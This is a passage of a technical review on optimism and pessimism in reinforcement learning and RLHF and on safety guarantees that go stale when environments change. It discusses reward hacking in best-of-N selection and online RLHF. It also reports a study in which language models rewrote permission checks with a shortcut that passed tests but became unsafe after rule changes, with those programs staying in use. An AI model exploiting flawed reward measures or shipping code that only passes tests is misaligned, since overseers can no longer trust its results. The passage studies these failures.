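The new bonus, GEB (general exploratory bonus), adds a term to the reward that depends on the reference model's probabilities and cancels the pull toward that model. Under the KL penalty, the simplest version maximizes the average of −π(y) over the reference model's answers, so training makes those answers less likely. Two other versions use different decreasing functions of π(y). In practice, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected answers, so that it doesn't make preferred answers less likely.

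They trained two open models for three rounds, using a reward model in place of the raters. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against its untrained version under the KL penalty.

| Training method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| DPO with the uncalibrated bonus | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 |
| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 |
| GEB, range of three versions | 79.71 to 81.00 | 74.34 to 74.98 |

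The second row of the table equals the first, as the proof implies. With a penalty based on the Hellinger distance instead, the uncalibrated bonus lowered the win rate by 1.2 points for Mistral and 2.9 for Llama. GEB's advantage over DPO is only one to three points, and the table has no error margins. On AlpacaEval, two versions of GEB scored above DPO's 25.7 per cent and the third scored below it. GEB barely changed the variety of the answers, with 84.2 to 84.5 per cent of four-word sequences distinct, compared with 84.2 per cent for DPO.

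A second experiment makes a stronger case. Li and colleagues took about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that the reference model, with 7 billion parameters, could solve in two tries. About 12,000 remained, all with correct answers that the model rarely produces. A program checked the answers, so no reward model could mislead the training. The models then had 16 tries at each test problem:

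| Problems solved | DPO | GEB |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8 to 93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6 to 65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2 to 29.5% |

This is the situation in which optimism should help most, because good answers are rare and feedback on them is reliable.

GEB still treats rarity as a stand-in for uncertainty, so an answer that the reference model seldom gives keeps its bonus even after raters have judged a thousand like it, whereas UCB's bonus would have shrunk. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead computes an upper-confidence bonus from the comparisons collected so far, which is larger where those comparisons are sparse, and reports improvements over strong online methods. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, also use an explicit uncertainty bonus, and prove that regret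 then grows only logarithmically for a broad class of penalties. Their algorithm must solve for the uncertainty in every round, which they acknowledge can be too demanding in practice.

### Pessimism when choosing among answers

Optimism depends on feedback that corrects mistakes. A reward model with fixed weights can't provide this feedback, because it gives a bad answer the same high score every time. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the user receives the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger N makes a large scoring error more likely. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of 512 is typically about 3 standard deviations above the average. Accuracy often rises with N at first and then falls, which is an example of reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a measure of success.

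Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract an uncertainty penalty from the score, as LCB does. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The predictor does badly on unusual answers, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The method chooses the answer with the highest

reward score − λ × (predictor's error)

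Earlier researchers used the same kind of error as a curiosity bonus, but Yu and colleagues use it as a penalty. They tested the idea on answers from a language model with 3 billion parameters, training the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answer when N is 512.

| Method of choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) |
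|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The gain of almost ten points on GSM8K is partly due to the large N. With the best N, the reward model alone reached 79.3 per cent, and the combination reached 82.6.

More surprisingly, the last row shows that choosing the most familiar answer, without the reward model, did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two tests. Much of the benefit may therefore come from preferring ordinary answers, and little from estimating their quality better. Yu and colleagues' examples fit this reading. In one, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The answer lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. Preferring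 ordinary answers works when the language model usually does roughly the right thing, but it would penalize an unusually good answer as much as a misleading one.

How unfamiliarity is measured also matters. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network, as the best-known curiosity method does, gave at most 74.9 per cent at N = 512. Larger predictors reproduced the features with about half the error but led to worse choices of answer. Yu and colleagues explain that an overly accurate predictor also reproduces the features of strange answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

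### Pessimism inside DPO

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) builds pessimism into DPO for fixed data. Earlier pessimistic versions needed to know how likely each recorded answer was under the model that wrote it, or needed a similar model as a substitute. Developers often can't know these probabilities. For example, UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons, includes answers from GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't see.

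Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains a slightly cautious DPO policy on each, by adding a small set of adjustable weights to a shared model. The final policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the *lowest* probability that any of these policies assigns it, after a correction that puts them on a common scale. Suppose three policies rate three answers as follows, and ignore the correction:

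| Answer | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Lowest | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Policy 2 gives C its highest rating, but the other policies don't, so C ends up with a low probability. The algorithm can't list every possible text to compute the last column, so it draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with probability equal to the lowest rating any policy gives that answer, divided by the rating from the policy that produced it. In the example it accepts 60 per cent of draws. When the policies disagree more, it rejects more draws and takes longer to answer.

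For problems with finitely many questions and answers, Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee like the one for LCB, that the learned policy is competitive with any policy the data cover well. Plain DPO needs data that cover every policy. In tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion, PEPO did better than DPO. However, PEPO's pessimism depends on disagreement among its policies, and policies that start from the same model may share that model's mistakes.

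### Can pessimism make reward hacking worse?

Developers may train a cautious policy on fixed data and then continue online with a learned reward. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a more cautious first stage made the second stage less safe, although staying close to familiar behaviour should help because the reward model is most accurate there. They used DPO to train three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, with β set to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, and then trained each version online on GSM8K problems. The reward was the average score of three small reward models, and they checked the answers separately.

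Sahoo and colleagues define the "Goodhart gap" as the reward models' score minus the true accuracy, each divided by its value at the start. Damage is the sum of this gap over training, counting only the times when it is positive. It was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. Their explanation is that conservative training narrows the range of answers, the reward models disagree more about answers in this narrower range, and online training exploits the disagreement.

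The evidence for this is weak. Three conditions fall into increasing order by chance one time in six, so the reported significance at the 5 per cent level can't be right. The gap was also negative for most of training, which by definition means accuracy held up better than the reward models' score.

Dividing by starting values causes a further problem. In the least conservative run, the gap fell to about −3 million. The formula adds roughly 0.00000012 to each starting value to avoid dividing by zero, so it would give a gap of this size if the first batch contained no correct answers and a later one had 36 per cent correct. Steps with such a gap add nothing to the damage, so one unlucky first batch could explain why this run looks the safest.

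The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the measurements well either. Entropy, which measures how varied a policy's choices are, was 0.81 to 0.82 for all three versions before online training and rose slightly afterwards for the most conservative one. That version's answers were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, not farther away. The reward models' disagreement did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09.

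The proof that conservatism reduces entropy supports the opposite conclusion. By the formula for the best policy, a larger β weakens the influence of the reward. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one has a reward one point higher, the best policy gives the better answer with probability 0.96 when β is 0.31 and 0.60 when β is 2.38, so the more conservative policy is more varied. Entropy also rises with β in Sahoo and colleagues' own detailed calculation, although they present it as confirming that conservatism reduces entropy.

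β also sets the strength of the online stage's penalty for leaving the starting policy, so the three runs differ in both stages and the results can't show which one caused the damage. Online training maximized the average of the reward models' scores and ignored their disagreement, so it included no pessimism about the reward. A fairer test would vary only the offline β, repeat each run several times and include a version that trains online on the lowest of the three scores.

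## When a safety guarantee goes out of date

A safety certificate is a proof or statistical bound that a policy or a set of states is safe. It always has the form of a conditional: if certain premises hold, the chance of a violation stays below a stated figure. SafeOpt's safe set, DOPE's cost limit and a shield's list of allowed actions are all of this kind. When the environment changes, the proof remains correct, but one of its premises may have become false. A change can break any of four premises:

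- *The data.* The records must come from the environment in which the agent now acts. Once a motor has worn down, measurements from when it was new are accurate but no longer relevant.
- *The model class.* The unknown function must belong to the family that the designer assumed. Stenger and colleagues note that SafeOpt's intervals depend on a bound on the function's norm and on the right kernel, and an ageing machine may start to behave more erratically than either allows.
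- *The bound on disturbances.* A robot that engineers certified for slight slipping has no guarantee after someone spills water on the floor.
- *The safety requirement.* If a hospital lowers the maximum dose of a drug, a policy that met the old limit may break the new one, although patients respond as before.

### How a pessimist becomes confidently unsafe

Option A from the running example caused harm in 2 of 100 trials. The upper end of its harm interval was 0.156, below the limit of 0.2. Suppose the true chance of harm then rises to 0.30. The agent pools old and new trials, and stops choosing A only when the upper end passes 0.2. The table shows how long this takes if 2 per cent of the earlier trials caused harm and exactly 30 per cent of the new ones do.

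| Trials before the change | Upper end at the change | Further trials before the agent stops | Harmful trials among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.156 | 27 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 1,168 | 350 |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | about 15,800 | about 4,700 |

More old data makes the agent slower to react. With 10,000 old trials, the true rate lies about 20 interval half-widths above the average, even though the agent's rule is pessimistic throughout. Pessimism protects against too little data, but here the agent has plenty of data about an environment that no longer exists. If it stops using A for a year and then returns to it, the interval is as narrow as before.

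SafeOpt makes this worse because it never widens a confidence interval, so its safe set can't shrink, as Baumann and colleagues point out. This is sensible if the machine stays the same, but if it drifts, SafeOpt keeps a setting certified as safe after the setting has become dangerous.

The simplest remedy is for the agent to use only its most recent trials. With a window of 100, it stops after 16 trials at the harmful rate in every row of the table, having caused about 5 harms. But with this window the half-width can never fall below 0.136, however long the agent runs.

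### TVSafeOpt: uncertainty that grows with age

Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, introduced TVSafeOpt, which widens every interval at each step by the most that the function could have changed since the previous one. A new measurement narrows the interval again. A setting counts as safe if

*lower end at a certified setting* − L·(distance) − (largest possible change in one step) ≥ h

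where L is the slope limit and h the safety threshold, as in SafeOpt.

In the earlier dial example, SafeOpt certified setting 5 because the lower end of the confidence interval at setting 4 was 50.3, the scores of neighbouring settings differ by at most 10, and the threshold was 40. If scores can also drift by 1 point per step, the same calculation gives 39.3, so TVSafeOpt does not certify setting 5. If the engineer takes no more measurements, setting 1, the original seed, drops out of the safe set after 19 steps, and the set is empty after 24. SafeOpt would still classify all five settings as safe.

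Li and colleagues first tested TVSafeOpt on an artificial problem in which the safe region moves back and forth. The seed became unsafe at steps 30 and 170, and TVSafeOpt detected this but SafeOpt did not. TVSafeOpt had 99.99 per cent fewer violations than SafeOpt and 66.9 per cent less regret, but its safe set covered 21 per cent less of the truly safe region.

Their second test was a simulated gas station with three compressors that wear down while demand changes. The goal was to use as little power as possible. Li and colleagues compared TVSafeOpt with SafeOpt and with "approximate optimization", the common practice of solving the problem with simplified constraints:

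| TVSafeOpt compared with | Unsafe settings in its safe set | Truly safe settings in its safe set | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | 70.4% fewer | 39.3% fewer | 42.1% higher |
| Approximate optimization | 96.8% fewer | 61.0% fewer | 178.3% higher |

Li and colleagues count a violation whenever a method lists an unsafe setting as safe, whether or not it ever tries that setting. A method can lower that count just by listing fewer settings, and TVSafeOpt did list fewer. For each truly safe setting on its list, it had about half as many unsafe ones as SafeOpt, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than 70 per cent. Regret measures power use above the ideal, so 42.1 per cent higher regret doesn't mean that the station used 42.1 per cent more power.

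TVSafeOpt's safety theorem requires a known bound on the speed of change, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this bound may be hard to obtain in practice. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) treats time as another input to the Gaussian process and predicts one step ahead. This removes the need for a separate bound on speed, but the method still requires a known bound on the function's norm, and that bound now also limits how abruptly the function can change over time.

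### VeRecycle: keeping what a local change leaves valid

Widening with age treats every setting as equally suspect. But often someone knows where a change happened, for example that an obstacle has appeared in one room of a warehouse. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) uses that knowledge to recover part of an existing certificate.

Their certificates are for a robot that must reach a target without entering a forbidden state, with probability at least ρ. The certificate is a function C that gives every state a non-negative number, such that:

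1. C is at most 1 in every starting state.
2. C is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every forbidden state.
3. Outside the target, C falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step, except where it is already 1/(1 − ρ) or more.

If a non-negative quantity starts at 1 and falls on average, the probability that it ever reaches k is at most 1/k. With ρ = 0.88, this quantity is at least 8.33 in the forbidden states, so the robot enters one with probability at most 0.12.

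After a change in a known region, VeRecycle finds the lowest value m that C takes there. The robot's chance of ever entering the region is at most 1/m. Even if every entry ends in failure, the guarantee is therefore still

min( ρ, 1 − 1/m )

provided that m is at least 1. If m is lower, nothing can be recovered. Lutz and colleagues prove that this is the best figure the old certificate can support without any knowledge of how the robot will move in the changed region.

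In their example, an obstacle appears in a room that the robot doesn't need to pass through, and the guarantee for its route falls from 0.88 to 0.70 because the certificate gave that room unnecessarily low values. On a longer journey across the warehouse, a spill reduces the original path's guarantee to zero. VeRecycle then picks another path, whose four segments have guarantees of 0.88, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.62. Their product is about 0.34, which is poor, but the robot gets it without new training.

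Lutz and colleagues compared VeRecycle with certifying from scratch on 63 combinations of a route and a changed room. The average guarantee was 0.59 for VeRecycle and 0.51 for new certificates. Each new certificate took about 15 minutes to compute, and VeRecycle was roughly a thousand times faster. For whole journeys, the average guarantee was 0.38 with VeRecycle, 0.42 when the old certificates were updated with further training, and only 0.20 when certifying from scratch. The old certificate is therefore worth keeping even for a team that has time to retrain.

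VeRecycle makes no assumption about how fast the change happens, but it requires knowing where it happens. A worn motor affects the robot everywhere, including at the start, where C is at most 1, so VeRecycle cannot reuse any of the old guarantee.

### Shields that estimate the new dynamics

When a robot's mass or grip changes, the agent can try to infer the change from how the robot moves. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. They train a set of neural networks in advance on varied dynamics. During use, the agent predicts its next state as a weighted sum of the networks' outputs, and recomputes the weights from recent movements without retraining.

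The shield then checks a sample of actions, predicting how far each would leave the robot from danger and subtracting a margin based on recent prediction errors. It picks at random among the highest-scoring actions that stay safe after the subtraction, and if none does, it takes the one with the best score. The margin comes from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound the next one. In its basic form, with 100 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2 per cent, the margin is the 99th smallest error. If the floor suddenly becomes slippery, the margin stays small after the first large error and jumps after the second. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version, but it also responds only after errors occur.

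Their theorem bounds the long-run share of unsafe steps by

δ + ε·(1 − δ)

where δ is the permitted failure rate of the predictions and ε depends on how often the shield can find a safe action. With δ = 0.02 and ε = 0, that allows 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. With ε = 0.1 it allows 118. The theorem puts no limit on ε other than 1, at which point the bound is empty.

Kwon and colleagues tested two kinds of simulated robot on four tasks each. They varied gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia between 0.3 and 1.7 during training, then tested the agents on values outside that range, with more obstacles. The shield, combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, consistently balanced reward and safety well. Competing methods did worse even though they received the true values of the hidden parameters. These results are encouraging, but each method had only three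 training runs, and the parameters stayed fixed within each episode. The shield also predicted only one or two steps ahead, so it could miss dangers that need a long braking distance. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if the training data cover extreme conditions poorly.

### Forecasting the next change

A shield that learns from its errors is always slightly late. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tries to act before the change. In a simulated motorway merge, traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise stay constant within an episode and may change between episodes. The agent estimates these conditions, predicts the next ones from their history, and requires more clearance from other cars when it expects danger. It also allows for error in the forecast. With a 30 per cent chance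 of new conditions in each episode, the collision rates were:

| Safety layer | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17.52% |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% |
| Constraint adapted to current conditions | 2.74% |
| Constraint adapted to forecast conditions | 2.03% |
| Forecast with an allowance for forecast error | 0.21% |

Forecasting alone helped only a little. Recognizing the current conditions and allowing for error in the forecast each made a much larger difference.

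The guarantee is that the car keeps its clearance for the next n steps with probability at least 1 − α − nq, where α is the chance that the forecast range misses the true conditions and q is the chance, at each step, that the clearance prediction is too high. With n = 10, α = 0.01 and q = 0.001, this is 98 per cent. The risks add up over successive 10-step stretches, so the bound falls to zero after 500 steps.

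A second paper, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), adds a check on whether the agent can adapt fast enough. The agent tightens its constraints when conditions are forecast to change faster than it has recently managed to adapt. In the hardest test, it averaged 1.55 violations, compared with 4.76 for fixed constraints and 165.10 for no constraints. Its reward was 8 per cent lower than with fixed constraints. But the agent read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would work in a car that has to infer them.

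Both methods assume that changes follow a pattern. Tomashevskiy states that the safety properties can fail if conditions change abruptly in a way the predictor has no basis for forecasting.

### When the requirement changes

The remedies so far assume that the definition of "safe" doesn't change. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when it does. In its experiments, language models repeatedly rewrote small programs that check permissions before acting, to make them more efficient. A common shortcut was to store a permission and check it again only if its version number changed, and programs with this shortcut passed every test.

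After four rounds of rewriting, Zhang and colleagues changed the rules. Permission now also depended on a grant higher up or on how sensitive a resource was, and either could change without altering the version number. In each of 72 histories, they took the latest program that had passed all the old tests and ran the new tests on it. Of these programs, 20 were unsafe, 37 were fully correct and 15 were wrong in other ways. They call the earlier test result a "certificate", but it is a record of passed tests and proves less than the bounds above.

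The figure of 20 in 72 is not a general failure rate. All 22 unsafe programs in use at the time of the change came from one of the three models, GPT-5.6 Sol. The more general finding is that when the system kept choosing programs by their old scores, the unsafe ones stayed in use for all six remaining rounds, even though a correct replacement was usually available. When the system tested each program against the current rules before running it, those tests found no unsafe programs still in use, but this took 23 per cent more test runs. Separate tests with unfamiliar combinations of events still found two unsafe programs, so recertifying a program can miss failures that the new tests don't cover.

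Detecting a failure didn't always stop it either. In 14 cases from a separate experiment, the current program and both proposed repairs failed the tests. A rule that kept the current program until a better one was found left the unsafe program running in all 14, while a rule that returned to the original program restored safety every time.

### What a sudden change does to each remedy

Suppose again that option A's chance of harm jumps overnight from 0.02 to 0.30. If the designer has assumed that it can rise by at most 0.001 per day, and the agent takes no new measurements, widening with age leaves A certified for another 44 days. To cover the jump, the designer would have to allow a rise of 0.28 per day, and then any certificate for A would expire overnight.

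Detection reacts faster. An alarm that sounds when 3 of the last 20 trials cause harm would typically go off about ten trials after the jump. At the old rate, the chance of a false alarm in a given 20 trials is less than 1 per cent. But the alarm needs three harms before it sounds, which makes it unsuitable when the harm is a crash. Detection can also miss gradual change. Li and colleagues compared TVSafeOpt with ETSafeOpt, a version of SafeOpt that responds when a test signals a change. ETSafeOpt detected that the seed had become unsafe at step 30 but missed the same problem at step 170, which they attribute to the test being insensitive to continuous change. In the compressor station, where everything kept changing, the test signalled a change so often that the safe set was soon empty. Widening with age is better suited to slow drift and detection to jumps, so a designer who expects both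 kinds of change has reason to use both methods.

Forecasting helps with a sudden change only if similar ones have happened before. Recertification works regardless of how fast the change was, but someone has to start it, and the environment must stay the same until it is finished. In the meantime, the agent needs something safe to do. A program that handles permissions can pause, as Zhang and colleagues recommend when no available version passes the tests, but a car in traffic can't simply stop working.

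When a safety guarantee goes out of date, an agent can use a backup policy if the same change hasn't invalidated that policy too. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the original program remained correct in all 72 histories because it checked with the permission service before every action and assumed nothing about when permissions could change. It was slower and more expensive than its successors but relied on fewer assumptions.

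## Whether a pessimistic agent stays competent as its environment changes

An agent that switches to a simple backup after every change can keep a clean safety record while doing its job worse each time. To stay competent, it also has to notice when an option it rejected has become good and when the option it relies on has become bad.

### Regret against a moving target

Ordinary regret can miss this kind of failure. Suppose option A pays 0.60 throughout, while option B pays 0.40 for 5,000 rounds and 0.80 for the next 5,000. Both average 0.60 over the whole run, so an agent that always picks A has no regret against the best single option. *Dynamic regret* compares the agent with the best option at each moment:

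D(T) = [μ₁* − μ₁(a₁)] + [μ₂* − μ₂(a₂)] + … + [μ_T* − μ_T(a_T)]

where μ_t(a) is the mean reward of option a in round t and μ_t* is the highest mean in that round. The agent that always picks A has a dynamic regret of 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,000. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments*, define it for Markov decision processes by comparing each episode with the best policy for that episode. They point out that it is never smaller than ordinary regret, which they call static.

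If every option can change completely in every round, nothing the agent learns helps it later. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) notes that no worst-case bound on dynamic regret is therefore possible without a limit on change. The usual limit is a *variation budget*, which caps the sum of the largest change in any option's mean from each round to the next. B's rise adds 0.4 to this sum. Another measure, path length, adds up how far the best choice moves. A rise in B from 0.59 to 0.61 adds only 0.02 to the first sum but also adds to the path length, because the best choice switches from A to B.

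### Why exploration never ends

In an environment that may change, an agent has to keep trying options that looked bad. Suppose A gives a reward of 0.60 per round and B gives 0.40. Trying B 10 times in 10,000 rounds loses 2 in reward and leaves at least one stretch of 909 rounds without a try. If B gives 0.80 during exactly that stretch, the agent doesn't notice and loses 182. Trying B 100 times at even intervals loses 20, but no stretch without a try is longer than 99 rounds, which limits the loss from a missed change to about 20 as well. More tries increase the first loss and reduce the second, so the agent can at best keep the larger of the two to about 0.2 × √T, where T is the number of rounds.

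Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, prove more generally that no policy can keep its regret below the order of √T both when nothing changes and when one option improves for a while. UCB's regret grows only as log T in a fixed environment. The theorem implies that this is a weakness when the environment can change, because an agent that tries bad options so rarely will take a long time to notice some changes.

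The loss is worse if the environment keeps changing. When changes divide T rounds into N stable periods and the agent has K options, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least on the order of √(NKT). If a change comes every 1,000 rounds, N grows in proportion to T, so the worst-case average regret per round doesn't shrink to zero.

### Windows and restarts for an optimist

An optimist that keeps all its data returns to B at longer and longer intervals. In the running example, with a fixed error rate of 5 per cent and B paying exactly 0.40, the agent tries B for the 50th time after about 47,000 rounds, for the 51st after 112,000 and for the 52nd after 492,000, and then never tries it again. If B rises to 0.80 just after the 50th try, the agent misses the rise for about 65,000 rounds and loses 13,000 in reward. When it next tries B, the good reward raises the upper end of B's confidence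 interval, and the agent stays with B.

Lowering the error rate over time makes the agent keep returning to B forever, but a single change can still greatly reduce its reward. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) constructs a case in which every option gives zero reward for a long time, so all the intervals shrink together. Then one option starts to give a reward of 1 and the others a small reward. If the agent picks one of the others next, the upper end of that option's interval rises above the rest, and the agent never tries the best option. With two options and a long enough run, UCB loses at least 0.15 reward per round on average.

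The obvious remedy is to discard old data. Sliding-window UCB computes its averages and intervals from only the most recent rounds. Discounting gives each record less weight as it ages, and a restart discards all records at fixed times. With a window of 1,000 rounds, the agent in the example tries B about 32 times per 1,000 rounds, which lowers its expected reward by 6.4. If B rises to 0.80, the agent notices within 1,000 rounds, because if it went that long without trying B, it would have no records of B left and the upper end of B's interval would be as high as possible. The delay therefore lowers expected reward by at most 200.

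Garivier and Moulines tested this in 2008 with three options over 10,000 rounds. Two had constant average rewards of 0.5 and 0.3. The third averaged 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it averaged 0.9. Ordinary UCB responded quickly to the rise because it had few observations of the third option. By the time the reward fell it had many, so it took a very long time to return to the 0.5 option. The window and discounting versions took much less time.

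Shortening the window limits how long the agent stays misled after a change, but makes it relearn what it knew. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that sliding-window UCB has a worst-case regret of at least the order of T^(2/3) over T rounds for any window length, even with at most one change, while another known algorithm achieves roughly √T. This difference matters less than it sounds, because with the published constants the lower bound for windows exceeds the other algorithm's upper bound only after about a trillion rounds.

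### The same remedy narrows a pessimist's options

Discarding data widens an option's interval, raising its upper end and lowering its lower end. Forgetting therefore makes an optimistic agent return to options it has neglected and a pessimistic agent avoid them even more.

Add a third option, C, with a mean of 0.55 over 100 trials and so a lower end of 0.414. Assume that the agent runs LCB, discards records older than 1,000 rounds, learns about an option only by choosing it, and gives any option without records a lower end of 0. Then:

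1. The agent picks A. Once the window holds nothing but trials of A, A's lower end is 0.557.
2. B and C get no new records, so their lower ends are now 0.
3. A's lower end stays above 0 as long as A pays more than 0.043, so the agent picks A in every later round.

B's rise to 0.80 changes none of these steps. A pessimist that kept all its data would also miss the rise, just as it would miss a better B in a fixed environment. Forgetting does extra harm when A declines. If A falls to 0.30 after 1,000 trials, a pessimist with a full record switches to C after about 1,100 more rounds. One with a window stays with A forever, because A's lower end settles at 0.257 and C's is 0.

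Safety limits narrow the choice in a similar way. If the chance of harm must stay under 0.2 and the agent has 50 options, even an option that never causes harm needs 87 trials to be certified as safe at an overall error rate of 5 per cent. A window of 1,000 rounds has room for enough trials to certify only 11 options, so the agent has to let certification lapse for the other 39. Similarly, TVSafeOpt's safe set shrinks unless the engineer keeps measuring.

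This is a derivation from the rule and not an experimental finding, and it fails if any of its assumptions does:

- Records of B may arrive although the agent never chooses B, or trials of A may carry information about B.
- The designer may know that B can only move within a narrow range, so that its interval stops widening.
- The agent may set aside some rounds for tests, as the budget methods described earlier do.
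- A may get so bad that its own lower end reaches 0, and the agent then has no reason to prefer it.

The derivation also doesn't show how often a narrow choice leads to poor results in real environments. If A stays good, the pessimistic agent loses little by knowing only about A.

### Changing rewards and changing limits

In a CMDP, the costs and limits can change as well as the rewards. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) gave the first guarantees for CMDPs in which rewards, costs and transitions all vary. Its algorithm restarts at fixed intervals, penalizes cost through a dual variable and uses optimistic estimates of both reward and safety. It requires the total amount of change in advance. It also requires either a known margin by which some policy satisfies the constraints in every episode, or the amount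 the constraints change between restarts.

Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, also use restarts and optimism, but show how to do without a known budget. They run several restart schedules and let a bandit algorithm choose among them. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, widen the confidence intervals in proportion to a quantity C. This adds up, over all episodes, how far the rewards and costs are from the best-fitting fixed values. The growth rates for K episodes, leaving out the size of the problem and logarithms, are:

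| Method | Regret | Benchmark | Excess cost | Can safe episodes offset unsafe ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, known slack | K^(2/3) | dynamic | K^(2/3) | yes |
| Wei and colleagues, known budget | K^(4/5) | dynamic | zero for large K | yes |
| Wei and colleagues, unknown budget | K^(8/9) | dynamic | zero for large K | yes |
| Stradi and colleagues | √K + C | static | √K + C | no |

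The first three rows use the signed sum of violations, which an agent can satisfy by alternating between exceeding the limit and staying below it. Ding and Lavaei justify this choice with the examples of supply chains and energy systems, where supply and demand only have to balance in the long run. The theorem that Wei and colleagues prove for a known budget guarantees zero excess cost only for very long runs. With five states, five actions, five steps and a slack of 1, it requires about 10⁵¹ episodes.

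The bound in the last row covers every violation, but its C can be large even when the total change is small. If one cost rises by 0.4 halfway through the run and stays there, the variation budget is 0.4 and C is 0.2 × K. The bound then grows in proportion to K and is too large to be useful. This result suits brief disturbances, while the variation budget suits rare but lasting changes such as B's rise.

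Some limit of this kind is unavoidable when constraints can change arbitrarily. A 2009 result shows that no algorithm can then keep both violations and regret sublinear, where regret is measured against the best policy that meets the constraints on average. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) studies whether, in bandits, the bounds can worsen only with changes in the constraints and not with changes in the rewards. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) bounds the sum of positive violations only for constraints with a fixed distribution. For constraints that change arbitrarily, it lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones and measures reward against a fraction of the optimum.

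These methods stay competent by being optimistic about cost and tolerating some violations. In a fixed environment, DOPE keeps its policy within the limit in every episode, but none of the bounds in the table guarantees this.

### Forgetting how to be safe

Neural networks have a further difficulty. When an agent trains on a new task, it changes the weights that made it good at the old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested whether safe behaviour suffers from this too. They compared eight algorithms, with five random seeds each, on three simulated tasks:

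- A running robot, HalfCheetah, has to stay under a speed limit. Every million steps, it loses a leg or gets one back.
- A four-legged robot, Ant, faces the same kind of limit and loses two legs at a time.
- A robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. The task changes every two million steps, and the sequence runs twice.

Some of the algorithms, such as CPO (constrained policy optimization), limit cost. Others use elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The researchers' own Safe EWC uses the same penalty and subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Forgetting is the drop in score from the level the agent had learned to its level when the task returns, so a negative figure means improvement.

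| Algorithm | HalfCheetah: reward | Forgetting | Cost | Arm: success rate | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID (limits cost) | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |

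On HalfCheetah, Safe EWC had the lowest cost and forgot little. The robot arm tasks were harder. CPO's violations spiked when the task changed from the faucet to the button, although the mug and the rule about it stayed the same. They spiked again when the button task returned, although CPO had already learned it. Safe EWC avoided these spikes but succeeded only 14 per cent of the time.

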